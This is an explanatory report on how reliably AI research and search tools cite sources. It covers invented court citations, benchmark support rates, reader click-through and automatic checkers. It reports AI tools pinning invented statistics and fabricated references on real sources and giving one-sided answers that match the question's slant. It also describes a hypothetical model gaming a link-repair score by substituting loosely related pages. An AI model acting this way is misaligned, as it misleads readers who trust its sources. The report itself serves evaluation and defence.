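Fabricated citations may be hard to detect because they often borrow from real work. A feature in *Nature* (2026) describes a citation whose title resembled that of a genuine 2021 preprint. The citation named *Nature* as the journal, though the preprint had never appeared there, and its identifier did not lead to the preprint. A lenient search could find the preprint and accept the citation, while a strict one would reject many genuine references that contain small mistakes.

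### Invented cases in court, and invented sources elsewhere

Courts provide the best-documented examples, because judges look up the cases lawyers cite and write about what they find. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,398 by early May 2026. Vaquill, a legal-software vendor, reported that it had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026.

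These totals don't measure how often lawyers file fake citations, because a case enters the database only if a judge notices the problem and discusses it. For many entries, the database lists the AI tool only as "Implied". When a decision names a tool, it is sometimes a specialist one. In April 2026, two US federal courts fined lawyers $2,500 each over invented cases. The database lists LexisNexis products for those filings, and a third entry names CoCounsel, another legal assistant. Lawyers using professional tools evidently still needed to check their citations.

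Invented cases have also passed from filings into rulings. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin attributes AI use to both the prosecutor and the judge. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

Lawyers caught citing fake cases don't always check more carefully afterwards. *ai hallucinations* (Masnick), a collection of posts on the news site Techdirt, describes lawyers for an American campaign group who cited fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who also cited a precedent that did not exist. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer shown during a web search.

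The Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with two such briefs in 2026. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal, it struck a brief full of fictitious cases, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline. Nebraska Public Media reported in March that the court called the brief "potentially AI-generated" (*Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline*, 2026).

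The second case, *State v. Smith*, came on 4 December. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court found two fictitious cases cited in a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted they did not exist and she had not checked enough, but said generative AI had not written that part of the brief. She could not explain where the citations came from, and the court did not determine their origin. It removed them and the arguments based on them, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel and repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

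An online tracker of AI failures listed *State v. Smith* as an AI incident, even though its rules exclude cases where the court has not established where the citations came from. The tracker linked to a real decision and accurately reported the lawyer's denial, so checking that the source existed would have revealed no problem.

Outside courts and journals, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In June, Hale (2026) covered one prominent consultancy case in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of AI hallucinations*. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five episodes in which AI-generated text or citations embarrassed governments. Zhao and colleagues suspect that invented sources are more common in such documents than in science, because they can't be checked against anything like a citation index. That is plausible, but nobody has done a comparable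 count.

### What an existence check can enforce

The easiest property of a citation for a program to check is whether the source exists, because the program doesn't have to understand the claim or the source. It requests an address or searches for a title and compares the result with the citation. A developer can run this check on every link before the user sees the answer. The check works regardless of who made the mistake or why. A search of a case-law database would have shown that the two cases in *State v. Smith* did not exist, whether they came from a chatbot or a person.

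The program must check more than whether a link opens. Rao and colleagues recount an early test in which ChatGPT produced five medical references that paired invented titles with the identification numbers of unrelated papers. A link built from such a number opens normally. The program would catch this kind of error only if it also compared the title on the page with the title in the citation, although Rao and colleagues write that checking addresses would catch it.

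Even a title search can become less reliable over time. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and appear only because other papers cite them. Their own audit accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title, so it would also accept an invented paper that enough papers had cited.

Real pages also disappear. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. If a tool saved a copy of each page when citing it, readers could check the claim later and would have proof that the page had existed.

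A link can pass all these checks even if the page doesn't support the claim. In the urlhealth experiment, a repair counted as a success if the new link worked, whether or not the page was relevant. A model that replaced an invented address with a loosely related real page would have improved its score while making the error harder to find, because a reader can spot a dead link with one click but has to read a live page to see that it is irrelevant.

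Existence checks still make other measurements less misleading. Some tests of citation quality cover only pages that the scorer can open. If 10% of links do not open and 90% of the rest support their claims, only 81% of all links give the reader usable support.

Checking that cited sources exist is a minor obstacle to someone who wants to mislead. It stops them from citing an imaginary study, but they can usually link to a real page on the same subject instead.

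## Real sources that do not support the claim

Suppose a research tool writes that 34% of small firms use AI and links to a government survey of small firms. The link works, the publisher is respectable and the survey covers the right subject, but the figure isn't in it. A reader can discover this misattribution only by looking for the number in the survey. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* reports this pattern in TrajectoryKit, an open-source research agent that repeatedly attached precise, invented statistics to sources that did not state them. The problem predates deep research agents, as Liu and colleagues found inaccurate citations in AI search engines in 2023.

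### Three tests for every citation

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers published a test of 14 models. Each model searched the web and wrote reports with links. A program paired every sentence with its citation, fetched the cited page and checked whether the link opened. A language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates.

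| Model | Questions that yielded a cited report | Link opened | Page was relevant | Page supported the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
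| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google nearly always linked to working pages, and more than 80% of their citations led to relevant ones. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the sentences that cited them. Newer models were not reliably better. The share of supported sentences fell from 77% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 54% with Opus 4.6, and from 59% with GPT-5.2 to 48% with GPT-5.4. The three open-source models usually failed to produce a cited report.

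If 77% of citations support their sentences, a report with 40 citations contains about nine that don't (40 × 0.23 = 9.2). Judging by Opus 4.5's relevance score, only about two of those nine would lead to a page on the wrong subject. The other seven would look fine until the reader searched the page for the cited fact. At GPT-5 Mini's support rate of 39%, about 24 of the 40 citations would not support their sentences.

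Several scoring rules may make these results look worse than they are. The judge gave no credit for uncertain cases, so a page it couldn't interpret counted the same as one that contradicted the sentence. Each link was also applied to the unlinked sentences before it, which is fair if they all came from the linked page, but any background sentence from elsewhere counted as a failure. The program compared each sentence with one source at a time, so a sentence comparing figures from two pages could fail twice.

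In the relevance test, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, which is fewer than a thousand words. Onweller and colleagues do not specify how much it received in the support test. If the limit was the same, a correct figure taken from page 30 of a report would have failed.

One lenient rule let the judge pass sentences whose facts were merely consistent with the page. The team adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but did not report how often it was right or which model it was. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes, because success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% fit a sample of 30 and cannot come from 130. Small differences between models therefore mean little. The gap between relevance and support is more convincing because it appears for all 14 models, though a more lenient scorer would probably have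 found a smaller gap.

### More searching, worse citations

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search by capping their tool calls (searches and page visits) at seven levels between 2 and 150.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: citations with support | Claude Opus 4.6: citations with support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
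| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The scores for working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92% at every level. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models suffer from information overload, in which they still find suitable pages but mix up which page contained which fact.

That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from a simpler explanation. A model that has made two searches has little to report and may stick to simple facts. After a hundred searches it may attempt more detailed claims and more comparisons, which are harder to support with a single link. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have needed to compare claims of similar difficulty.

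The paper gives no sample sizes for this experiment, and the scores at two calls could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and five for Opus 4.6. The 17% may be a fluke. GPT-5.4's score barely changed between 30 and 100 calls, and it reached 48% in the main test, where the commercial models made between 73 and 211 calls. A fall from about 80% to about 40% is more plausible. Even so, a long list of sources is poor evidence that a report is careful, and a report may deserve less trust when the tool searched for longer.

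### Two matrices and a one-sided answer

In *DeepTRACE*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 303 questions to search and research tools from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and You.com, using the versions available to the public on 27 August 2025. There were 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies, and 135 questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

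For each answer, their software filled in two grids, with a row for every statement and a column for every source the tool listed. In the citation matrix C, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the support matrix F, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Then:

- Citation accuracy = (cells that are 1 in both C and F) ÷ (cells that are 1 in C)
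- Citation thoroughness = (cells that are 1 in both C and F) ÷ (cells that are 1 in F)

The paper's worked example has seven statements, five sources and seven citations. Four of the citations lead to a source that supports the statement, so accuracy is 4 ÷ 7, or 57%. The support matrix shows ten pairs in which a source supports a statement, and the tool cites four of them, so thoroughness is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. The matrix can also show that a source on the tool's list supports a statement even though the statement's citation links to a different page. Checking the citations alone would miss this.

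Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put the accuracy of deep research tools at 40% to 80%. GPT-5's deep research mode scored 79%, You.com's 72%, Microsoft Copilot's 62% and Perplexity's 58%. Gemini's figure is 50% in the paper's results table and 40% in its text. Ordinary AI search tools were generally less accurate. Four products scored 40% to 68%, and GPT-5 with plain web search scored 31%.

The judge was GPT-5, whose verdicts agreed moderately with human verdicts (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks). The software also left out the roughly 15% of pages it could not open, so the scores don't reflect dead links and paywalls. Other figures in the paper look unreliable. For three of the tools, the share of statements relevant to the question and the share of relevant statements without support add up to exactly 100%, although they measure different things. The citation accuracy figures are safer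 to use than the rates of unsupported statements, which reach 97.5% for Perplexity's deep research mode.

Many answers to the debate questions were one-sided, a problem that no check of individual citations would catch. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues called an answer one-sided unless it included at least one statement for and one against. By that low standard, 55% of GPT-5 deep research's answers were one-sided, as were 63% of Perplexity's, 80% of Gemini's and 95% of Copilot's.

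Some of this one-sidedness is what the user asked for. One question was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and a list of reasons answers it directly. But GPT-5 also gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same debate, each time taking the side that the question favoured. Two people who disagreed could each have received a long report, with mostly sound citations, supporting their own view.

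An answer's balance does not indicate how well its citations support it. You.com's ARI mode gave no one-sided answers, but only 39% of its citations supported their statements, while GPT-5's deep research had the best citation accuracy and was one-sided more than half the time. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one-sidedness can arise without bad intent. What an agent finds early affects its later searches, which documents it opens and when it stops, so the pages it reads are a skewed sample of those available. A report can then represent every page it cites correctly and still reach a misleading conclusion.

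### Why the figures differ so much

Other tests give quite different numbers. On *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), the citation accuracy of four deep research agents ranged from about 78% for OpenAI's to 90% for Perplexity's. In *DRACO* (2026), by Zhong and colleagues, the best citation score was 65%. The rankings also vary between tests, with OpenAI's agent well ahead of Perplexity's in the later DeepTRACE results.

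Much of the difference comes from what the researchers count. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* scored AI-Q's reports on 50 questions at 88% for citation precision, but at 65% on the same questions for citation recall, which also counts claims that have no citation. DeepResearch Bench's accuracy score covers only statements that have a link, so a tool can do well on it while leaving difficult claims uncited. DRACO grades each report against criteria written for the particular task, so its 65% isn't a share of citations.

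*DREAM* (2026) counts missing citations against a system's citation integrity score. An open-source agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored under 5 out of 100, mainly because it rarely attached sources to its claims, though it scored best of the three systems for factual accuracy and writing. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 54% in Onweller's test, which scored only sentences covered by a citation.

Failure rates are highest when whole answers are scored. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which 50% to 90% of responses from seven models lacked full support from their sources. But for GPT-4o with web search, only about 30% of individual statements lacked full support. Both findings can hold because one bad citation is enough to fail a whole response. If each citation had a 77% chance of supporting its claim and errors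 were independent, an answer with ten citations would be free of errors only 7% of the time (0.77 to the tenth power).

The questions matter too. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *LiveResearchBench*, counted errors per report. When GPT-5 collected facts on a broad topic, an average report contained 13 unsupported claims. When it wrote a market analysis, the average was 44. Open Deep Research, an open-source system, went from 20 to 68. These are counts and not rates, so longer reports have more chances to fail, and a claim with five citations could add up to five errors if none of the five pages supported it. (The text of the paper gives Open Deep Research about 92 unsupported claims per market report, but in its own table that is the total for all citation errors, including dead and irrelevant links.)

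The same model can rank near the top on one test and near the bottom on another. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 invented clinical questions and relevant sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to follow every claim with a word-for-word quotation. An AI judge decided whether each quotation, on its own, supported every detail of the claim.

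| Model | Onweller and colleagues: web reports, page supports the sentence | Zhang and colleagues: clinical answers, quotation supports the whole claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 39% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69% | 25% |

GPT-5 Mini had the lowest score of the commercial models on the web and the highest of all 14 models on the guidelines. Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, largely because it left claims uncited or altered the wording of quotations, which Zhang and colleagues counted as failures. A model's support rate depends on the task and the scoring rule, so neither score is its true rate. A developer who advertises a tool as "90% supported" without giving those details tells a buyer very little.

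### Where the support gets lost

A misattribution can begin long before the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026) reports citation recall on 20 questions of 59% for AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit. AI-Q's coordinating component caused most of the errors in its reports, while in MS-Agent the coordinator and a component that writes individual chapters caused almost equal shares.

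MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit also made different kinds of errors. In MS-Agent, 99% of the coordinator's errors were citation mistakes, and its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers could not open. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, including the invented statistics. The researchers suspect the difference comes more from the models than from the design, since TrajectoryKit ran a small open-weights model at every stage, but they did not test this by swapping the models.

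Some errors passed through several components intact. In one case, a search component fabricated a claim, and the note-taking and coordinating components passed it on without changing it. Comparing the report with the notes would not have exposed the error, because the two matched exactly. To catch such an error, a developer has to compare the final sentence with the original page.

Simple changes to AI-Q helped a little. The one-sentence ban on uncited information raised precision from 88% to 91%, and raw snippets raised it to 94%. Each change also raised recall from about 65% to 70%, but its standard errors were three to four points, so that gain could be partly due to chance.

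In many cases, the evidence exists but the model cites the wrong source for it. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, tested six research agents and found that 10% to 15% of claims had no support in anything the agent had read. Another 7% to 21% were supported by a page the agent had read, but not by the one it cited. The researchers chose the 100 test questions because they tended to provoke errors, and a quarter were deliberately unanswerable, so error rates should be lower in ordinary use. But wrong citations made up between a third and two thirds of each agent's failures.

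*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek with controlled tests of the same companies' models. Some claims matched pages that the model had found in its search but not cited.

In the clearest case, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 supplied an exact quotation for 98% of its clinical claims. Nearly all of the quotations supported at least part of the claim, but only 37% of the claims had quotations that supported every detail. When the researchers searched the guideline sections given to the model for better quotations, the share of claims with full support rose to 85%. The guidelines supported most of what Opus 5 wrote, but it had quoted too little of them to show this.

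Software can help make a tool more reliable by looking for a better passage after the model has finished writing, but a passage found this way can't serve as an audit trail.

### Conclusions drawn from sound sources

Kosmos, an AI system for scientific research, nearly meets a strict citation requirement. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kosmos* that the system takes a dataset and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites either a published paper or a notebook containing the code and results of an analysis. An average run covers about 1,500 papers and 42,000 lines of code. Many of the researchers who built and tested Kosmos work for Edison Scientific, the company behind it.

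They took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to judge each one. The scientists confirmed 79.4% overall, but the results varied by type:

| Type of statement | Confirmed | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Findings from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and the total. With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Unlike the measurements above, this one tested whether the statements were true, not whether the citations supported them. The scientists did not see the papers or code that Kosmos had cited. They ran their own analysis or searched the literature themselves, so a true statement would have passed even if its citation was useless.

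The pattern still makes sense, because a citation can point to the evidence behind a conclusion but not to the reasoning that combines it. In one run, Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled. It found higher levels of certain nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which cells can make from scratch or by recycling old material. It found no strong correlation with the raw materials for new production, so it ruled that out and concluded that the cells were recycling. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data were a single snapshot. Ruling out new production would have required measurements over time. A reader who followed the link would have found a real notebook with real correlations, but would have needed some biochemistry to see that they didn't settle the question.

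*When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology, with mixed results. It recommends treating such a system's output as hypotheses for people to try to disprove. The advice is sensible, but following it takes far more work than opening a link.

### What is known about the newest models

Published support rates for web research appear to stop with models released in the first half of 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some later tests cover newer models, but they measure something other than support or measure it in a narrower setting.

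The clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, from September 2026, is the most informative of these. Besides Opus 5, it included Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose quotations fully supported 74% of its claims, and Kimi K3, whose quotations fully supported 33%. But the models worked from sections of four guidelines that another program had already chosen, so they didn't have to search the web or judge which pages to trust.

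In November 2026, *CompareDR* graded reports by nine research products on 40 questions. GPT-6 in ChatGPT Deep Research scored highest for evidence, with 86 out of 100. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Research got 70, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in Gemini Deep Research got 46. These marks combine the quality of the sources with how well they support the claims, so an 86 does not mean that 86% of citations were sound. The main judge was GPT-5.5, which may have favoured GPT-6's writing because both are OpenAI models. When people compared pairs of reports, the grading system's verdict on evidence matched theirs only 59% of the time, the lowest agreement among the five qualities they rated.

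*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in October, but its main scores measure how much of a subject a report covers. Opus 5 ranked first of 16 systems, with 57%. A report could score well on coverage even if all its links led to the wrong pages.

The older percentages may no longer hold, and newer models may not have solved the problem. Opus 5 is more capable than GPT-5 Mini by most measures, but it did less than half as well at backing up its clinical claims with quotations.

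### Could software enforce support?

Software can check fairly well whether a source supports a claim when the material is simple. Zhan and colleagues built a checker that was right 95% of the time on a standard set of claims drawn from Wikipedia and 87% on a set of scientific claims.

Suppose a developer runs a checker that is 87% accurate on the report with 40 citations, 31 of them sound. If it is equally accurate on sound and bad citations, it catches about eight of the nine bad ones and wrongly rejects about four of the sound ones. Deleting everything it rejects would leave 28 citations, about 27 of them sound, raising the share of sound citations from 77.5% to roughly 96%.

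A checker would probably be less accurate on real reports, because their sentences are longer than test claims and often draw on several pages. Agreement between AI judges and people in the studies above was also only moderate. The checker might make mistakes on the same sentences as the model that wrote the report, particularly if both came from the same company. Even an accurate checker would not detect that a report was one-sided.

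The honest user would also lose four well-sourced claims if the tool deleted them. The developer could instead keep all 40 citations and mark the 12 that the checker rejected, so the reader would know which pages to open first.

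## Whether readers check the sources

Marking the doubtful citations in a report helps readers decide which pages to open first, but a citation works as a safeguard only if a person or a program compares the source with the claim. The available figures suggest that people who read AI answers rarely do this.

### How often people open the links

The best-known figure comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary on the results page. Users clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits to those pages. 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources, according to Pew's *Google users are less likely to click on links*.

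The 1% could be too low or too high. The researchers recorded only the first three links in each summary, and they reran the searches in April, when Google may have generated different summaries. But when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they credited the click to the summary. The Deep Dive (2025) reports that Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

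A newer experiment gives a slightly higher figure. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) compared 396 Americans randomly assigned to use Google as usual with 374 whose browser hid the AI Overviews. The experiment ran in January and February 2026, and hardly anyone noticed the change. When Google had produced an Overview, people who could see it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people who couldn't, so the summary was partly replacing the reading of sources. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen reported that links inside the Overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks. If that means 8% of the 0.38, people opened about three cited links per hundred Overviews.

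Chatbot users may also rarely open the sources they are shown. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* describes a leaked OpenAI file in which links to one top-performing page were displayed 610,775 times and clicked 4,238 times, or 0.69%. This rate is per link, so a user would be more likely to open at least one link in an answer that has several.

These figures are for search and chat, and people may behave differently with a long research report. A doctor reading about drug interactions has far more reason to open a source than someone looking up a film's running time. But some of the clicks won't have been checks, because people also follow links to read more.

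### What citations do to trust

Links can influence readers who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions in March 2024 and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomised how many citations a person's answers came with (zero, one or five) and whether those citations were relevant or taken from other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and its web address showed only when the person moved the mouse over the number.

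Trust ratings averaged 7.7 for answers without citations, 8.1 for those with one and 8.2 for those with five. Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their evidence for random citations is weak. In their analysis, relevant citations added 0.39 points, and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones. Random citations therefore scored only about 0.13 points higher than none, a difference that the researchers did not test separately across all answers and that could easily be due to chance. They also treated about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

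Some of the 0.27-point gap in ratings between answers with relevant citations and answers with random ones probably comes from differences between the people in the two groups. A random citation looked just like a relevant one until someone hovered over it, and people hovered on fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations. To produce the whole gap, those few people would have had to lower their ratings by nearly three points, but the answers with random citations that people had checked still averaged 7.55.

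Participants checked a citation on 193 of 1,976 answers, and checking was associated with lower trust. Checking was not randomised, so what they saw may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts, as the researchers' theory predicts. The number of citations was randomised, and it affected checking. Of the people shown five citations, 58% checked at least one during the experiment, compared with 25% of those shown one.

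In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) report a larger experiment that showed a smaller effect on trust. In March and April 2024, they randomly assigned 4,927 US adults to different versions of Google's AI answers to nine questions. Adding reference links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. For seven of the questions, some people saw a version with one broken or irrelevant link, which made no significant difference to trust. People spent about six seconds longer on each answer when it had links, but Li and Aral found no sign that they noticed the bad ones.

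The paper's conclusion that references induce trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken" goes a little too far, because the altered answers had one bad link among good ones, and the results don't show how people would react to a list of fakes. But a reader of a research report is more likely to find one bad link among good ones than a list of fakes.

The most telling case may be one of Google's own mistakes. Its answer about government policies to fight inflation included remedies for deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Li and Aral did not change the text, and people who saw the answer with its links trusted it more than people who saw it without them.

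### When specialists do the checking

Readers who know the subject and take their time should do much better. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist proposed research questions in an area where they had published, received AI-written reports on those questions, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. They then judged about 40 claims per report. A quarter of the items they saw were hidden tests with known answers, mostly real sentences that the researchers had altered to add a realistic error, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The specialists knew about these tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

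Working without AI help, the specialists judged 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 known-answer claims in the test set were deliberately falsified. Even if the specialists misjudged all 23 of the others, they must also have misjudged at least 33 of the falsified claims.

The specialists' task was harder than checking a citation, though, because they had to judge each claim against the scientific literature as a whole, which can take hours, rather than compare a sentence with a page. The 60.8% suggests that a specialist's reading of a report, without close checking, is weak protection, but it doesn't mean that experts miss four in ten bad citations.

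Huang and colleagues then tried a different division of labour, called Audit-then-Score. An AI agent checks the same claims and gives a verdict with its evidence. When the agent disagrees with the current verdict, the specialist compares the two explanations and changes the verdict only if the agent's is stronger. The next round starts from the corrected verdicts and uses a more capable agent.

| Round | Agent whose verdicts the specialists reviewed | Accuracy on known-answer claims | Claims needing expert work |
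|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

In the first audit, the specialists were initially right on 87 of the 143 known-answer claims and the agent on 104. All the counts here are calculated from the published percentages. The specialists changed their minds on 32 of the 40 claims where only the agent was right, and kept their answers on 19 of the 23 where only they were right. They ended with 115 correct answers, more than either had alone, so they weren't simply deferring to the agent. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the claims a second time, an effect the experiment doesn't separate from the agent's help.

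Checking was still slow with the assistance. The project took more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims in 20 reports, an average of about 25 minutes per claim, or 20 hours per report.

### What a spot check can catch

Few people will spend 20 hours checking a report they requested to save time. A reader is more likely to open a couple of links. Suppose the report has 40 citations and nine don't support their claims, which is roughly the number expected from the best model's 77% support rate. If the reader opens two at random, the chance that both support their claims is 31/40 × 30/39, or about 60%, so the chance of opening at least one bad citation is about 40%.

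If someone plants a single falsehood in an otherwise sound report with 40 citations, a reader who opens two of them at random has a 5% chance (2/40) of opening the one attached to the falsehood.

| Citations opened, out of 40 | Chance of meeting at least one of nine bad ones | Chance of meeting a single planted one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 5% |
| 5 | 74% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 95% | 25% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 50% |

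If a report cites 40 sources, a reader who checks ten at random will nearly always discover careless sourcing, but will miss a single planted falsehood three times out of four. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the reader would have to check 38 of the 40.

This assumes that the reader recognises a bad citation on checking it. If the reader recognises only 60% of the bad citations they check, the chance that two checks will catch one falls from 40% to about 25% for the careless report, and from 5% to 3% for the planted falsehood.

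A bad citation is also a useful warning about the ones the reader didn't open, but only if the reader takes it that way. Ding and colleagues expected people who had checked a random citation to trust the next few answers less, but found no significant drop in trust. They had few such cases, so the evidence is weak but discouraging.

A sensible reader can choose which sources to check rather than picking them at random. Someone deciding whether to approve a drug trial can open the three or four citations that the decision depends on. A planted falsehood has to affect the decision to do much harm, so it may well be in one of the claims those citations are meant to support. Choosing links this way improves the chance of catching a falsehood far more than opening a few extra at random, although it fails if the reader misjudges which claims matter.

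### Automatic checkers

A program can check all 40 citations. The simplest kind compares each claim with the passage cited for it, as the AI judges described earlier do, so it can't assess claims without citations.

Other checkers search for evidence themselves. Older ones usually split a text into small factual statements, search the web for each, and compare it with short extracts from the results. Huang and colleagues' DeepFact-Eval first reads the whole report to work out what a sentence means in context. It then searches for relevant documents, summarises them, and checks each one again with detailed questions about what the summary left out. If it still doesn't have enough evidence, it searches again.

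On the DeepFact test set, four older checkers running on GPT-4.1 were right on only 53% to 59% of claims. They tended to reject a claim when they couldn't find a short extract that matched it. One of them, SAFE, rejected about 59% of the supported claims. GPT-Researcher, a research agent that the DeepFact team adapted for checking, accepted 99% of the supported claims, but a third of everything it accepted was unsupported, often because it relied on a source that was only on the same general topic. DeepFact-Eval scored 83% with GPT-4.1 and 87% with GPT-5. Judging from the published scores, the GPT-5 version seems to have accepted about a fifth of the unsupported claims.

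The real error rate may be higher, because DeepFact-Eval helped produce the verdicts used to score it. If it persuaded a specialist to change a verdict, its answer was then counted as correct, and if they both made the same mistake, nobody checked the verdict again. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can fit the test to the habits of the agents involved, and they plan periodic expert reviews. They also tested DeepFact-Eval on three outside sets of claims, including SciFact, where it scored 85%, and Factcheck-Bench, where it scored 82%. They then examined the cases in those two sets where it disagreed with the original labels, found many of the labels faulty, and raised their estimates to 95% and 93%. These higher figures may be too high, because examining only the disagreements can't uncover errors that the checker shares with the labels.

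Cost limits how often a developer would run such a checker. With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 a claim, or about $46 for 40 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the total to about $8 but lowered accuracy to 76%.

The checker may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the report. Suppose a study found that a drug lowered blood pressure in people over 65, and a research tool writes that the drug lowers blood pressure. If the tool's model dropped the age limit because it gives little weight to such details, a checker that runs on the same model may accept the sentence for the same reason. A checker that misses a fifth of bad citations at random would leave about two of the nine in the report. One that made all the same mistakes as the writing model would leave all nine, and the report would still be marked as checked.

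In the first DeepFact audit, the specialists were wrong on 56 of the known-answer claims and the agent on 39. Both were wrong on 16 claims, close to the 15 or so expected if their mistakes were unrelated. So a person and an AI checker seem to make largely unrelated mistakes, which is a good reason to use both. Huang and colleagues also had agents review each other's verdicts. In every pairing, the result was better than the reviewed agent's own score, including when both agents ran on GPT-4.1, so two checkers can run on the same model without making identical errors. Neither result isolates the case that matters most here, a checker running on the model that wrote the report.

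A developer can reduce the risk by using another company's model as the checker. It would also make sense to copy DeepFact's hidden tests by slipping sentences with known errors into the text the checker reviews and counting how many it misses.

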